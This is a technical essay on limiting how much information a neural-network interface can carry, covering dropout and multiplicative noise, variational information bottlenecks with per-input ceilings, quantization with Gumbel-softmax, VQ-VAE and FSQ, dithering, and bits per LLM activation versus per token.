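Binary dropout, probably the most familiar noise in neural networks, sets each value to zero with a fixed probability. The surviving values are exact, apart from a constant rescaling in some versions, and one exact value is enough to carry a packed message. Suppose the encoder writes the same packed number into ten coordinates and dropout removes each independently with probability one half. The probability that all ten disappear is 1 in 1,024, and otherwise the decoder can read the complete message from any survivor.

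Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, proved in general that binary dropout leaves the mutual information infinite under the conditions in which Amjad and Geiger found it infinite without noise. The proof relies on dropout sometimes keeping every value. For any other random pattern of zeros and ones, including patterns that never keep every value, the information is either infinite or zero, and it is zero only if the patterns almost always block the network completely.

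Additive noise can have a similar flaw if it takes only coarsely spaced values. When a program generates noise in a 16-bit format and adds it to a 32-bit signal, the signal's finest digits usually pass through unchanged. Generating the noise at full precision and rounding the sum to a coarser format prevents this.

Gaussian dropout multiplies each value by a random factor with mean 1 instead of deleting it. Adilova and colleagues proved that continuous multiplicative noise makes the mutual information finite under certain conditions. The proof requires a bounded input and activation functions with limited slopes. The noise factors must be independent of one another given the input, with bounded differential entropy and bounded average squares. The average logarithm of the signal's nonzero magnitudes must also be finite.

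Multiplicative noise does not cap the information an encoder can send, even if that information is finite for one network and one distribution of inputs. The noise grows and shrinks with the signal, so the encoder can use different orders of magnitude as symbols. Taking logarithms turns z = s × D into log|z| = log|s| + log|D|, where the noise is additive. Very small signals are as useful on this scale as very large ones, and an upper bound on |s| still leaves log|s| with no lower bound. Adilova and colleagues construct an example in which the input is bounded but comes so close to zero that its average logarithm is minus infinity, which violates the last condition of their theorem.

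Suppose a 32-bit floating-point signal must lie between −1 and 1 and is multiplied by a random factor with a standard deviation of 0.1. The encoder can send 1, ½, ¼ and so on down to 2⁻¹²⁶, with either sign. A decoder that picks the power of two closest in ratio to the received value errs less than once in 500 uses, so the signal can carry 254 symbols, or almost 8 bits. Additive noise with the same standard deviation limits the same signal to 3.3 bits. A designer who wants to keep multiplicative noise can cap the information by also enforcing a minimum magnitude, but it is simpler to add a little Gaussian noise afterwards, which hides differences between very small signals.

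### Discrete messages between trained agents

Noise also changes the kind of code that training finds. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) trained groups of agents that had to exchange information to earn a shared reward. In one task, based on a riddle about prisoners, the agents visit a room one at a time and can communicate only through a light switch. One agent must announce when everyone has visited the room.

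During training, the sender produces a real number m. The system adds Gaussian noise to m and squashes the sum to between 0 and 1 with a logistic function. Gradients flow from the receiver back to the sender, so training adjusts the message directly to reduce the receiver's error. After training, the system transmits only whether m is positive, which is one bit.

Without noise, the agents learned values of m clustered around the centre of the range, but with noise the values split into two separate groups. The logistic function is steepest near m = 0, where a little noise changes the message a lot, and almost flat far from zero, where the same noise has little effect. A sender therefore reduces the receiver's errors by moving its outputs away from zero in both directions. This is consistent with Smith's theorem that the best bounded signal for Gaussian noise uses finitely many values, although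 training is not guaranteed to find that optimum.

Making the messages binary took strong noise when the agents could gain by sending more than one bit in a message. Foerster and colleagues tested this with a game in which each agent had to guess the digit that the other saw. Identifying one of ten digits takes four yes-or-no messages, which a five-step game allowed. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, replacing the real-valued messages with single bits after training did not hurt performance in that game. In a two-step game, which allowed only one message, the same change cut performance to about 70% of its training level, because the agents had learned to put extra information into the real number and rounding destroyed it. The researchers estimated that when the standard deviation is above 2, a receiver can reliably tell only two values apart.

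That estimate describes reliable use over the middle of the logistic curve. It is not a cap, because the system adds the noise before squashing the signal. Squashing turns m = −20 and m = −40 into roughly 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, both near zero, but a decoder that takes logarithms can easily tell them apart, even with noise of standard deviation 2. Bounding m before adding the noise would give a true cap. In the finished system, Foerster and colleagues get their one-bit limit from the threshold.

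### Noise and mixed features

A designer may also want to know what each interface value represents. This is difficult when one neuron responds to several unrelated features of the input, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is that the network has more features to represent than neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can also arise when the network has enough neurons for every feature, and that noise inside the network is one possible cause.

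Random starting weights sometimes link two features most strongly to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the overlap. If 256 features are each assigned at random to one of 1,024 neurons, about 32 pairs will share a neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models. It adds that a neuron's mixed responses alone do not reveal their cause.

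Noise can also spread one feature over many neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) cites work by Marshall and Kirchner in which noise such as dropout forces a network to store features redundantly. The paper's own experiments measured how many neurons a network would need to represent its features without interference, and dropout lowered this number. The two findings are compatible because a network that stores each feature several times has room for fewer features. Individual neurons can then be harder to interpret even though the network represents fewer features.

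However, Bricken and colleagues found that networks trained on images with added Gaussian noise learned neurons that stayed off for most inputs and specialised in distinct visual features. They suggest that noisy training might reduce polysemanticity. But their noise entered before the encoder's weights, so a neuron with near-zero weights on most of the image would receive little of it. Noise added at the interface reaches every neuron directly, so the result may not apply there.

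A tight limit could mix features even without noise. In a toy model, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, found that the best use of limited dimensions gives the most important features their own neurons, makes less important ones share, and drops the least important entirely. An experiment to isolate the effect of noise would have to compare a noisy interface with a noiseless one that has the same limit in bits. None of these studies made that comparison, so noise is a possible but not established cause of unreadable interfaces.

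The way a designer bounds the signal probably also affects how features are spread across coordinates. If each coordinate has its own limit and there are more coordinates than features, copying a feature into k of them multiplies its signal-to-noise ratio by k, so training favors spreading features out. A limit on the total norm removes this advantage because the copies share the same power. But it doesn't favor keeping features separate either, because Gaussian noise of equal variance in every coordinate has the same distribution in every direction. A code that gives each feature its own coordinate therefore works no better than a rotated version that mixes them.

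## Training a variational information bottleneck and turning it into a cap

With fixed noise, the designer decides before training how much information the interface can carry, whereas a variational information bottleneck (VIB) learns this during training. The encoder sets the noise level for each input, and the loss penalizes the distance between the encoder's output and a reference distribution. The model can use more bits on some inputs than on others. The penalty discourages the model from using more bits but doesn't set a maximum, so a designer who wants one has to add it.

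### The information bottleneck objective

Tishby and colleagues introduced the information bottleneck in 1999. They wanted an interface value Z that reveals as much as possible about a label Y, the thing the decoder should predict, within a fixed allowance of information about the input X:

maximise I(Z;Y) subject to I(X;Z) ≤ I_c

In practice, researchers usually replace the allowance I_c with a price β:

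maximise I(Z;Y) − βI(X;Z)

When X, Y and Z each take finitely many values, the best encoder satisfies an equation that Goldfeld and Polyanskiy give in their tutorial. In the notation used here it is

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z))/β)

The encoder most often maps an input to interface states whose label predictions resemble the input's own, and a lower β strengthens this preference. Both p(z) and p(y|z) depend on the encoder, so the algorithm starts from a guess and recomputes each distribution from the others until they stop changing. It needs the probability of every combination of input and label, which nobody has for photographs. An exact solution is practical only for small probability tables or when X and Y are jointly Gaussian.

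### From mutual information to a trainable loss

In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) replaced both mutual informations with bounds that a neural network can compute. Each bound holds because KL divergence is never negative.

The information about the label is

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + average of ln p(y|z)

Here p(y|z) is the true probability of each label given the interface value. It depends on every input that could have produced z, so the model cannot compute it. The decoder supplies an approximation, q(y|z). For any z, the average of ln p(y|z) exceeds the average of ln q(y|z) by exactly D(p(y|z)‖q(y|z)). Dropping this non-negative gap gives

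I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of ln q(y|z)

The label entropy H(Y) does not depend on the network, so raising the bound means lowering the average of −ln q(y|z), the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers already minimise.

The information about the input is

I(X;Z) = average of ln (p(z|x)/p(z))

The encoder defines p(z|x), but p(z) is again an average over all inputs. Alemi and colleagues substitute a reference distribution r(z), which can only increase the result:

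I(X;Z) ≤ average over x of D(p(z|x)‖r)

The right-hand side is the rate. The gap, D(p(z)‖r), vanishes when the interface values, taken over all inputs, follow the reference distribution. Combining the two bounds gives the loss for one training example:

loss = −ln q(y|z) + β D(p(z|x)‖r)

To make this computable, Alemi and colleagues use a Gaussian encoder. For each of the d coordinates of the interface, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which a smooth function keeps positive. Their reference distribution is a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. For handwritten digits, the encoder had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and produced 256 means and 256 standard deviations. The decoder was a single linear layer followed by a softmax.

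Training also needs a gradient through the random draw of z. The model draws ε from a standard Gaussian and sets

z = μ + σε

This is the reparameterization trick. The noise ε doesn't depend on the weights, so for a given ε, z is a differentiable function of μ and σ. A single draw per example gives a gradient estimate that is correct on average. If the target is the input and β is 1, the same loss trains a variational autoencoder.

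### The cost of one coordinate

For a Gaussian encoder and a standard Gaussian reference, the KL divergence of one coordinate is

D = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats

Suppose the encoder outputs μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. Then

D = ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 2.32 nats, or about 3.3 bits

Moving the mean from 0 to 2 accounts for 2.9 of these bits, and reducing the noise accounts for the rest. Once σ is small, each further halving adds nearly one bit. The mean's contribution grows with its square, so a mean of 4 adds 11.5 bits. When the encoder draws the coordinates independently, the total is the sum of the bits for each coordinate.

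The training program computes the rate without sampling z. The network outputs μ and σ for each input, so the formula gives the exact divergence for that input, and averaging over a dataset gives the exact rate on that dataset. Mutual information is harder to compute because p(z) is a mixture with one Gaussian for every input. *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* bounds the mutual information by comparing every pair of inputs in a batch. For 128 inputs, this takes thousands of comparisons, while the rate takes 128 evaluations, but the pairwise bound should be closer to the true value.

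The rate can be high even when z carries no information about x. For example, if the encoder outputs μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 for every input, the rate is 3.3 bits. Training the reference distribution can shrink the gap between the rate and the information z carries, by moving the reference to where the values of z are. *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* cites work by Chalk and colleagues that fits the scale and shape of the reference during training for this reason. It also mentions that Achille and Soatto used an "improper" reference, whose total probability is infinite. This reference still gives a usable penalty, but the divergence from it can be negative, so it no longer bounds the number of bits.

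### Why a low rate is not a cap

The rate averages over the training inputs. Suppose the divergence is 1 bit on 99% of inputs and 500 bits on the other 1%:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 500 = 5.99 bits

The mutual information over this mixture of inputs is then at most 6 bits. If the model later receives only the rare inputs, the same formula gives a bound of 500 bits per use. At β = 0.01, the rare inputs add only about 0.035 nats to the average training loss, so a reduction of that size in the average task loss is enough to offset this penalty.

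The penalty never applied to inputs outside the training set, so an unfamiliar image can push a mean to 100, which gives a divergence of about 7,200 bits in one coordinate. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) cites work in which the rate of a single input helped to detect examples unlike the training data. This works because unfamiliar inputs tend to have different rates from familiar ones.

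A histogram of divergences on test data can reveal large values that the average hides, but it cannot show that no larger value exists.

### Predicting from twelve samples, or from the mean

Alemi and colleagues often predicted a label by averaging the decoder's label probabilities over 12 samples of z. This uses the interface 12 times. The samples are independent given the input, so together they carry at most 12 times the information of one sample. With a rate of 45 bits per sample, the bound for the whole prediction is 540 bits.

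With fixed noise, the increase can be much smaller. In the earlier example, averaging 16 runs did not quite double the cap. But a VIB encoder can vary σ. One sample reveals little about σ, but a decoder that receives all 12 can estimate it from their spread, so repeated sampling gives the encoder a second way to send information.

Alemi and colleagues found that, at the best settings of β, predictions from one sample were about as accurate as predictions from 12. A designer can therefore usually use a single sample with little loss of accuracy.

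Some implementations pass the mean μ to the decoder instead of sampling. This removes the bound, because it is equivalent to setting σ to zero. As σ approaches zero, the term −ln σ² grows without limit, and so does the divergence. In tests on manipulated digit images, Alemi and colleagues forced every σ to zero and saw no noticeable change in their results, so here too you can't tell from accuracy that the bound is gone.

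The same can happen even if no one turns the noise off. Alemi and colleagues observed that as β approaches zero, training pushes σ towards zero and makes the network nearly deterministic.

### Holding every input below a ceiling

The min–max identity for capacity implies that a VIB becomes a hard cap if the model keeps every input's divergence below B bits. Like a bound on the signal, this ceiling has to come after the encoder's last trained operation and stay in place when the model is in use.

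One way is to shrink the encoder's output towards the reference distribution. The model computes the total divergence D over all coordinates, in the same units as B, and sets

t = min(1, B/D)

It then replaces each mean μ with tμ and each variance σ² with 1 − t(1 − σ²), and samples z from the new Gaussian. An output already below the ceiling does not change. This keeps the divergence within the ceiling because D is a convex function of the means and variances and equals zero at the reference, so moving a fraction t of the way from the reference to the original output gives at most a fraction t of the original divergence.

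With μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and a ceiling of 2 bits, t is 0.60. The new values are μ = 1.20 and σ = 0.74, and their divergence is 1.1 bits, which leaves 0.9 bits unused. A numerical search along the same path finds t = 0.79, which gives μ = 1.57 and σ = 0.64 and uses the full 2 bits. Either way, one value of t applies to the whole interface, so the encoder can still divide its budget among the coordinates in any proportion. The decoder must receive only z, because any information it gets from μ, σ or t directly would bypass the cap.

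A designer can instead limit each coordinate separately. *Accelerating Relative Entropy Coding with Space Partitioning* (2024), a study of data compression, solves the Gaussian formula for the mean. For a budget of δ nats and a given σ, the largest permitted mean is

|μ| = √(2δ + 1 + ln σ² − σ²)

A budget of 2 bits is 1.39 nats. It allows a mean of up to 1.67 when σ = 1 and 1.46 when σ = 0.5. Below σ = 0.15, even a mean of zero exceeds the budget because the noise is so low. The model therefore has to enforce a minimum σ as well as clip the mean.

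Flamich, Markou and Hernández-Lobato (2022), in *Fast Relative Entropy Coding with A*, coding*, solve the same equation for the noise. Their network chooses a mean with |μ| < √(2δ), and the layer computes the variance that makes the divergence exactly δ:

σ² = −W(−exp(μ² − 2δ − 1))

Here W is the Lambert W function, the inverse of w·e^w, which software can evaluate quickly. At 2 bits, a mean of 0 has a noise level of 0.15 and a mean of 1.5 has 0.54, so stronger signals have more noise. Flamich and colleagues designed the layer to let a group of coordinates share one value of δ, which simplifies compression. To cap the information, δ must also be a constant that neither training nor the input can raise.

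Their experiment suggests that this restriction worsens compression only slightly. With 20 latents, the model would in theory need 1.44 bits per pixel to store images of handwritten digits, against 1.43 for an ordinary variational autoencoder. With 50 latents, it would need 1.44, against 1.40. These are reconstruction models, so the result may not carry over to other tasks or to tighter limits on information.

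#### Latents on a sphere

The von Mises–Fisher distribution is the counterpart of a Gaussian on the surface of a sphere. The encoder outputs only a direction μ, a vector of length 1, and the model draws a point z on the sphere with density proportional to exp(κ μ·z). When the concentration κ is 0, every point is equally likely, and larger values gather the points around μ.

The reference distribution is uniform over the sphere. Turning μ to a new direction turns the whole distribution with it and leaves the reference unchanged, so the divergence depends only on κ and the number of dimensions. Xu and Durrett (2018), in *Spherical Latent Spaces for Stable Variational Autoencoders*, give the general formula, which involves Bessel functions. In three dimensions it reduces to

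D = κ coth κ − 1 + ln(κ/sinh κ) nats

For κ = 10 this is 2.9 bits, and for κ = 100 it is 6.2 bits. If the designer fixes κ, every input has the same divergence, and the capacity cannot exceed it. The bound is exact because an encoder that uses all directions equally often produces interface values that are uniform over the sphere, which makes the mutual information equal to the rate.

To sample z, the model draws a number w, the component of z along μ, and then a random unit vector v perpendicular to μ. It sets z = wμ + v√(1 − w²). The distribution of w does not depend on μ, so gradients reach the encoder as they do with the Gaussian reparameterization trick.

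A constant divergence has no gradient, so training doesn't push the model to send fewer bits than the cap allows. *S2vNTM* (2023), which uses these latents to find topics in text, lists this as a drawback because the divergence term then regularises the model less. It does no harm if the designer only wants a maximum. Letting the network choose κ would restore the push towards fewer bits, but it would remove the cap unless the model also limited κ. Xu and Durrett found that a fixed κ trained more stably and performed better than a learned one.

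#### Mixing with the reference

A model can also limit the divergence by sometimes discarding the encoder's output. *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2020) uses the encoder's value with probability p and otherwise draws z from the reference distribution. If the encoder's output has a finite divergence D, the mixture's divergence is at most pD, by convexity. In the paper, a network computes p from part of the input, so there is no fixed ceiling, but keeping p at or below B/D for every input would set one at B. A long message could still occasionally arrive whole. With B = 5 bits, for example, an encoder output with a divergence of 500 bits could get through once in a hundred uses, whereas shrinking means and variances blurs every sample.

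### Constraints that fix only the average

Many training methods set a target for the average amount of information without limiting the amount for each input. A common one raises β during training when the average rate is above the target and lowers it when the rate is below. This can bring the average to the target, but the example in which some inputs carry 1 bit and others carry 500 would still satisfy a 6-bit target.

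*Proto-LeakNet* (2025), a system that traces synthetic face images to the model that made them, adds the penalty |D − c| to its loss. This soft penalty applies whether D is above or below the target c, which rises steadily during training so that information can grow without collapsing to zero at the start. *Taming VAEs* (2018) presents GECO, a general mechanism for training variational autoencoders under constraints. It argues for constraining reconstruction quality instead of the amount of information, because designers can specify quality in more meaningful ways. The amount of information is then whatever that quality requires.

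Even an exact correction can control the wrong quantity. *Exploring the Dimensions of a Variational Neuron* (2026) gives each neuron a small random latent state and keeps its mean energy, the average of μ² over coordinates and inputs, within a band. One version rescales the values after each training update so that the energy returns exactly to the band. The paper uses this energy as a proxy for information, which is reasonable while the variances stay nearly constant. But the average energy can be 1 even when one input in a hundred has an energy of 100 and the others have 0.

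### Choosing β and avoiding collapse

Without a hard cap, only β limits the rate, and finding out how many bits a value of β allows requires training a model and measuring its rate. Alemi and colleagues tried values across many orders of magnitude. At β = 0.01, their digit classifier had a rate of about 10 bits, while their classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, had a rate of about 45. With β = 0, the ImageNet model's rate exceeded 10,000 bits.

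The digit classifier's error rate rose steeply once β passed roughly 0.01, where the interface carried less than the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. With two coordinates instead of 256 and a more flexible Gaussian, the model still predicted well at β = 0.1, so a β that works for one architecture can be too high for another.

Alemi and colleagues suggest a shortcut for choosing β. When β is too small, averaging over 12 samples gives better predictions than using one. This advantage disappears at about the β that performs best, so a designer could look for that point using only the training data. Alemi and colleagues did not study this extensively, and the most accurate β may not meet an information budget.

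Above a critical β, the encoder's output collapses to the reference distribution for every input, so the rate is zero and the decoder can do no better than guess. Sometimes this is the optimum, because transmitting any information would add more to the penalty than it would take off the task loss. But training can also end there when a better solution exists. Early on, the decoder has not yet learned to use z, so the task loss gives the encoder little guidance, while the penalty pulls it towards the reference at every step. Once z is pure noise, the decoder learns to ignore it, and the task loss no longer pushes the encoder away from the reference.

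Xu and Durrett measured this in variational autoencoders that reproduce sentences. With a three-layer network, the rate fell to 0.00 nats. A one-layer network kept 3.37 nats and reached a lower loss, even though the larger network could in theory do anything the smaller one could. Annealing the penalty's weight from 0 to 1 over the first 20 passes through the data raised the rates to 1.05 and 6.52 nats, respectively. A one-layer model with von Mises–Fisher latents kept 18.6 nats, about 27 bits, because the encoder cannot reduce its divergence when κ is fixed. This model also had the lowest loss of all.

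*Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) reviews other remedies. Free bits stops penalising the divergence once it falls below a threshold. Another method passes the encoder's means through a batch normalization layer with a fixed scale, which guarantees a minimum average divergence. Because these methods only set a minimum, a designer can combine them with a maximum. The paper's own remedy does not combine as well with a maximum, because it replaces the divergence of each input with a penalty on the distribution of interface values over all inputs. Like the MMD penalty, this does not limit how much information the interface carries if the encoder can shrink its own noise.

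### When the input determines the label

When each input has only one correct label, copying that label is optimal for every β between 0 and 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues trace this to the shape of the trade-off curve F(r), which is the most label information an interface can carry when it carries r bits about the input. F(r) can never exceed r or the label entropy H(Y), and when the input determines the label, it equals the smaller of the two. The curve therefore rises with slope 1 until r equals H(Y), then stays flat.

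Maximising F(r) − βr means finding the point where the slope of F equals β. No part of this graph has a slope between 0 and 1, so the optimum is at the corner for every β between 0 and 1. Most classification datasets produce a graph of this shape, since each image appears once with one label. A small amount of label noise rounds the corner only slightly.

The remedy is to square the penalty:

maximise I(Z;Y) − βI(X;Z)²

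On the rising part of the graph this becomes r − βr², which is largest at r = 1/(2β), so each value of r before the end of the rise now has its own β. To get r = 2 bits, the designer would choose β = 0.25. *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* notes that any penalty that rises more and more steeply with the information has the same effect.

Kolchinsky and colleagues compared the two penalties on handwritten digits, using an interface of two numbers with Gaussian noise. The ordinary penalty produced only three kinds of solution. At β = 0 the interface carried about 8 nats, or 11.5 bits. For small positive β it carried the 3.3 bits of the label, and above β ≈ 0.45 it carried no information. In theory this last change should happen at β = 1, and they attribute the difference to practical details of the optimisation.

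With the squared penalty, raising β merged the ten digits into fewer clusters, from ten at β = 0.05 to six, three and finally one. The amount of information carried still did not follow the formula closely. At β = 0.5 the formula gives 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, but the network put the digits 1 and 7 in separate clusters and the other eight in a third. If the digits are equally common and the clusters well separated, this clustering carries about 0.92 bits.

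The designer of a VIB has to choose between squaring the average rate and averaging the squared rates. In the 1-bit and 500-bit example, the first gives a penalty of 36 and the second gives 2,501. Averaging the squares discourages rare, long messages far more, but it is still a soft penalty. A hard ceiling avoids the problem with β because the designer sets the number of bits directly.

A limit on mutual information also does not determine which information gets through. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that an interface can meet any limit optimally by sending the complete label some of the time and a blank otherwise. For ten classes and a 2-bit limit, it would send the label 60% of the time. The objective does not favour a coarser description, such as one that groups similar classes together.

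### Charging only for information beyond the label

The VIB charges for all information about the input, including what the decoder needs to predict the label. Fischer, who also co-wrote the VIB paper, proposed the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), which charges only for the excess:

minimise I(X;Z|Y) − γI(Y;Z)

The first term is the information that the interface carries about the input once the label is known. Because Z depends on the label only through the input, this term equals I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z). CEB therefore has the same optima as the ordinary bottleneck with β = 1/(1 + γ), so γ = 1 corresponds to β = ½. It also has the same problem when the input determines the label. In theory, every positive γ then gives the same optimum, where the interface carries the label and nothing else. Fischer treats that optimum as the goal and calls it the minimum necessary information.

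The trainable version differs more from a VIB. CEB replaces the single reference distribution r(z) with a backward encoder b(z|y), which gives a separate distribution for each label. The loss for one example is

loss = ln p(z|x) − ln b(z|y) − γ ln q(y|z)

Training fits b(z|y) to the interface values of inputs with label y. The encoder can then place different classes far apart without penalty, but it is penalized for differences between inputs of the same class.

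The average of ln p(z|x) − ln b(z|y) is an upper bound on the excess information, which Fischer calls the residual information. This average is easier to interpret than the rate. The ImageNet classifier had a rate of 45 bits but needed only 10 to identify one of 1,000 classes, and we can't tell from the rate alone whether the other 35 bits describe the image or result from a loose bound. An average of zero would show that, over the inputs used to compute it, the interface carried no information about the image beyond its label.

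The residual is also an average, and computing it requires the true label, which is not available when the model is in use. The designer can still impose a hard cap by freezing the backward encoder after training and adding a layer that shrinks each output until its divergence from the nearest b(z|y) is at most B bits. If the reference is an equal mixture of the distributions for all M labels, no input's divergence from it exceeds B + log₂ M. With ten labels and B = 1, the interface can carry at most about 4.3 bits per use.

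## Quantizing the interface and counting its states

A designer can also limit information by allowing the interface only a finite number of states. The mutual information between the input X and the interface Z is H(Z) − H(Z|X). When Z has countably many outcomes, H(Z|X) cannot be negative, and no distribution over N outcomes has an entropy above log₂ N. An interface of d values with L levels each has L^d states, so

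I(X;Z) ≤ d log₂ L

The proof holds for any encoder weights, any noise and any distribution of inputs. If the values have different numbers of levels, the limit in bits is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of those numbers. For example, four values with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels have 1,000 joint states and carry at most 9.97 bits.

The levels can be any numbers and can be learned during training, but they have to be the same for every input. If the encoder could set new levels for each input, the choice of levels could carry information.

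### Training through a rounding step

Rounding gives training no useful gradient. A small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. The most common remedy is the straight-through estimator, which rounds in the forward pass but computes gradients as if the rounding were absent. In code, the model computes

ẑ = z + sg(round(z) − z)

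where sg ("stop gradient") tells the software to treat its contents as a constant. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.4, which rounds to 0, and the decoder would do better with a larger value. The copied gradient raises 0.4 a little at each step. The decoder sees no change until the output passes 0.5 and the rounded value jumps to 1. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021), which credits the method to Bengio and colleagues, describes these gradients as biased but effective.

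#### Gumbel-softmax

Gumbel-softmax trains a choice among K options, which can carry at most log₂ K bits. The encoder gives each option j a probability π_j. *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) describes how to sample from these probabilities. The model draws a uniform random number u_j for each option, computes the noise g_j = −ln(−ln u_j), and picks the option with the highest score ln π_j + g_j. This selects each option j with probability exactly π_j. Because picking the highest score has no useful gradient, training replaces it with a softmax over the scores, each divided by a temperature τ.

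The softmax outputs K real numbers that add up to 1. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) notes that they become one-hot, meaning a single 1 and otherwise zeros, only as the temperature τ approaches 0. At any higher temperature, the log₂ K limit does not apply. For scores of 0.2, −0.5 and −1.0, the outputs are 0.556, 0.276 and 0.168 at τ = 1, and about 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.000006 at τ = 0.1. The second set looks almost one-hot, but in both cases τ times the logarithm of the ratio between the first two outputs is 0.7, the difference between their scores. The decoder therefore receives scores with fixed noise and no bound on the signal, so the amount of information is not limited. The limit applies only if the model passes on the chosen option itself. Many software libraries have a "hard" setting that does this and uses the softmax only for gradients.

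#### Codebooks

In a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), the levels are whole vectors. van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, trained a codebook of K vectors together with the encoder and decoder. The model replaces the encoder's output z with the nearest codebook entry e, and the decoder receives only e. Each use carries at most log₂ K bits, however many dimensions the vectors have. The loss is

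loss = reconstruction loss + ‖sg(z) − e‖² + β‖z − sg(e)‖²

The straight-through gradient bypasses the codebook, so the second term is needed to move the chosen entry towards the encoder's output. The third term keeps the encoder's output close to the codebook. A weight of β = 0.25 worked well, and values from 0.1 to 2.0 gave similar results.

One model compressed photographs of 128 × 128 pixels to a 32 × 32 grid of codes. With 512 codebook entries, each code carries 9 bits, so an image takes 9,216 bits instead of 393,216. The reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. Another model used three codes, or 27 bits, for each frame from a simulated 3D environment. Its reconstructions mostly kept the room layout and nearby walls, but the fine texture came from the decoder rather than the codes. In a comparison on small photographs, the VQ-VAE needed 4.67 bits per dimension,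 compared with 4.51 for a variational autoencoder with continuous latents.

van den Oord and colleagues also tried to train with a soft version of the nearest-entry step that hardens gradually. It failed because the decoder always learned to invert the soft version, so the model never quantized anything.

Large codebooks often go partly unused. Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, found that a VQ model used less than half of its entries once the codebook exceeded 2,048. Another of their models, which estimates depth from photographs, relied on a procedure that replaces unused entries with copies of popular ones. When they switched this off, usage fell from 99% of 4,096 entries to 0.78%, or about 32 entries. Each code then carried at most 5 bits, rather than the nominal 12.

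Unused entries waste capacity, but the cap still holds. They count towards it because an unfamiliar input might select them. A designer can lower the cap by deleting them after training.

#### Finite scalar quantization

Mentzer and colleagues propose finite scalar quantization (FSQ), which needs no codebook. The encoder usually outputs fewer than ten values. The model squashes each value into a fixed range with a tanh function and rounds it to a whole number, using straight-through gradients to train through the rounding. The number of states is the product of the number of levels for each value, and Mentzer and colleagues recommend at least five levels per value. To replace a codebook of 4,096 entries, they suggest five values with 7, 5, 5, 5 and 5 levels, which gives 4,375 states, or 12.1 bits.

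FSQ performed almost as well as VQ and used nearly all its states.

| Task | Measure | VQ | FSQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation | FID (lower is better) | 4.51 | 4.53 |
| Depth estimation | Error (lower is better) | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Labelling every object and region | Panoptic quality (higher is better) | 43.4 | 43.2 |
| Colouring photographs | FID (lower is better) | 16.90 | 17.55 |

The image generator in the first row has 1,000 states per code, or about 10 bits, but it represents each image as a 16 × 16 grid of codes. The cap for a whole image is therefore about 2,550 bits.

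The formula for the levels also needs checking. *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (2025), a survey, defines FSQ as rounding (L/2)·tanh(z). With L = 4, this produces five levels (−2, −1, 0, 1 and 2), so ten values can carry 23.2 bits instead of the 20 that four levels would allow. Mentzer and colleagues' code avoids the extra level by shifting the range when L is even.

### Dithering: rounding that acts like noise

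Dithering adds a random offset to a value before rounding it. Suppose the levels are whole numbers and U is uniform between −½ and ½. The encoder sends K = round(y − U), and the decoder adds U to get K + U, which has exactly the same distribution as y plus new uniform noise. Agustsson and Theis (2020), in *Universally Quantized Neural Compression*, use this to remove a mismatch in image compression, where many models train with added noise but round values in use. With dithering, the encoder can send whole numbers while the decoder gets the kind of noisy values it trained on. Both sides need the same U, which they can generate from a shared random seed, as *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains.

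Rounding and uniform noise also have the same capacity. If y lies between 0 and L − 1, adding uniform noise of width 1 gives a value in an interval of width L, so the differential entropy of that value is at most log₂ L bits. The noise itself has a differential entropy of zero, so the mutual information is also at most log₂ L bits. An encoder reaches this limit by sending only whole numbers, all equally often.

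If the decoder does not know U, it receives only K. *Privacy-Aware Compression for Federated Data Analysis* (2022) points out that dithering is then equivalent to randomized rounding, where 0.3 becomes 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the other 70%. Let y be uniform between 0 and 1, so that K is either 0 or 1. Plain rounding conveys 1 bit about y. Dithering conveys 0.72 bits to a decoder that knows U and 0.28 bits to one that does not.

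None of these exceeds the 1-bit cap, so the cap holds even when the decoder knows the dither U. A decoder can subtract additive noise that it knows, but it cannot recover digits lost to rounding. The dither has to be secret only if the designer relies on it to keep the information below log₂ L. In that case, the designer also has to count repeated runs, as with additive noise.

Noise added after rounding may not reduce the information an interface carries. *Universal Rate-Distortion-Perception Representations for Lossy Compression* (2021) notes that if the noise is narrower than the gap between levels, the decoder can remove it by rounding again, so no information is lost.

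### Bits in an activation and in a token

Every number format is a form of quantization. A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. An activation with 4,096 dimensions can hold up to 65,536 bits at 16 bits per value, or 16,384 bits at 4 bits per value. One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can hold up to about 17 bits, so the 4-bit activation has room for more than 960 tokens.

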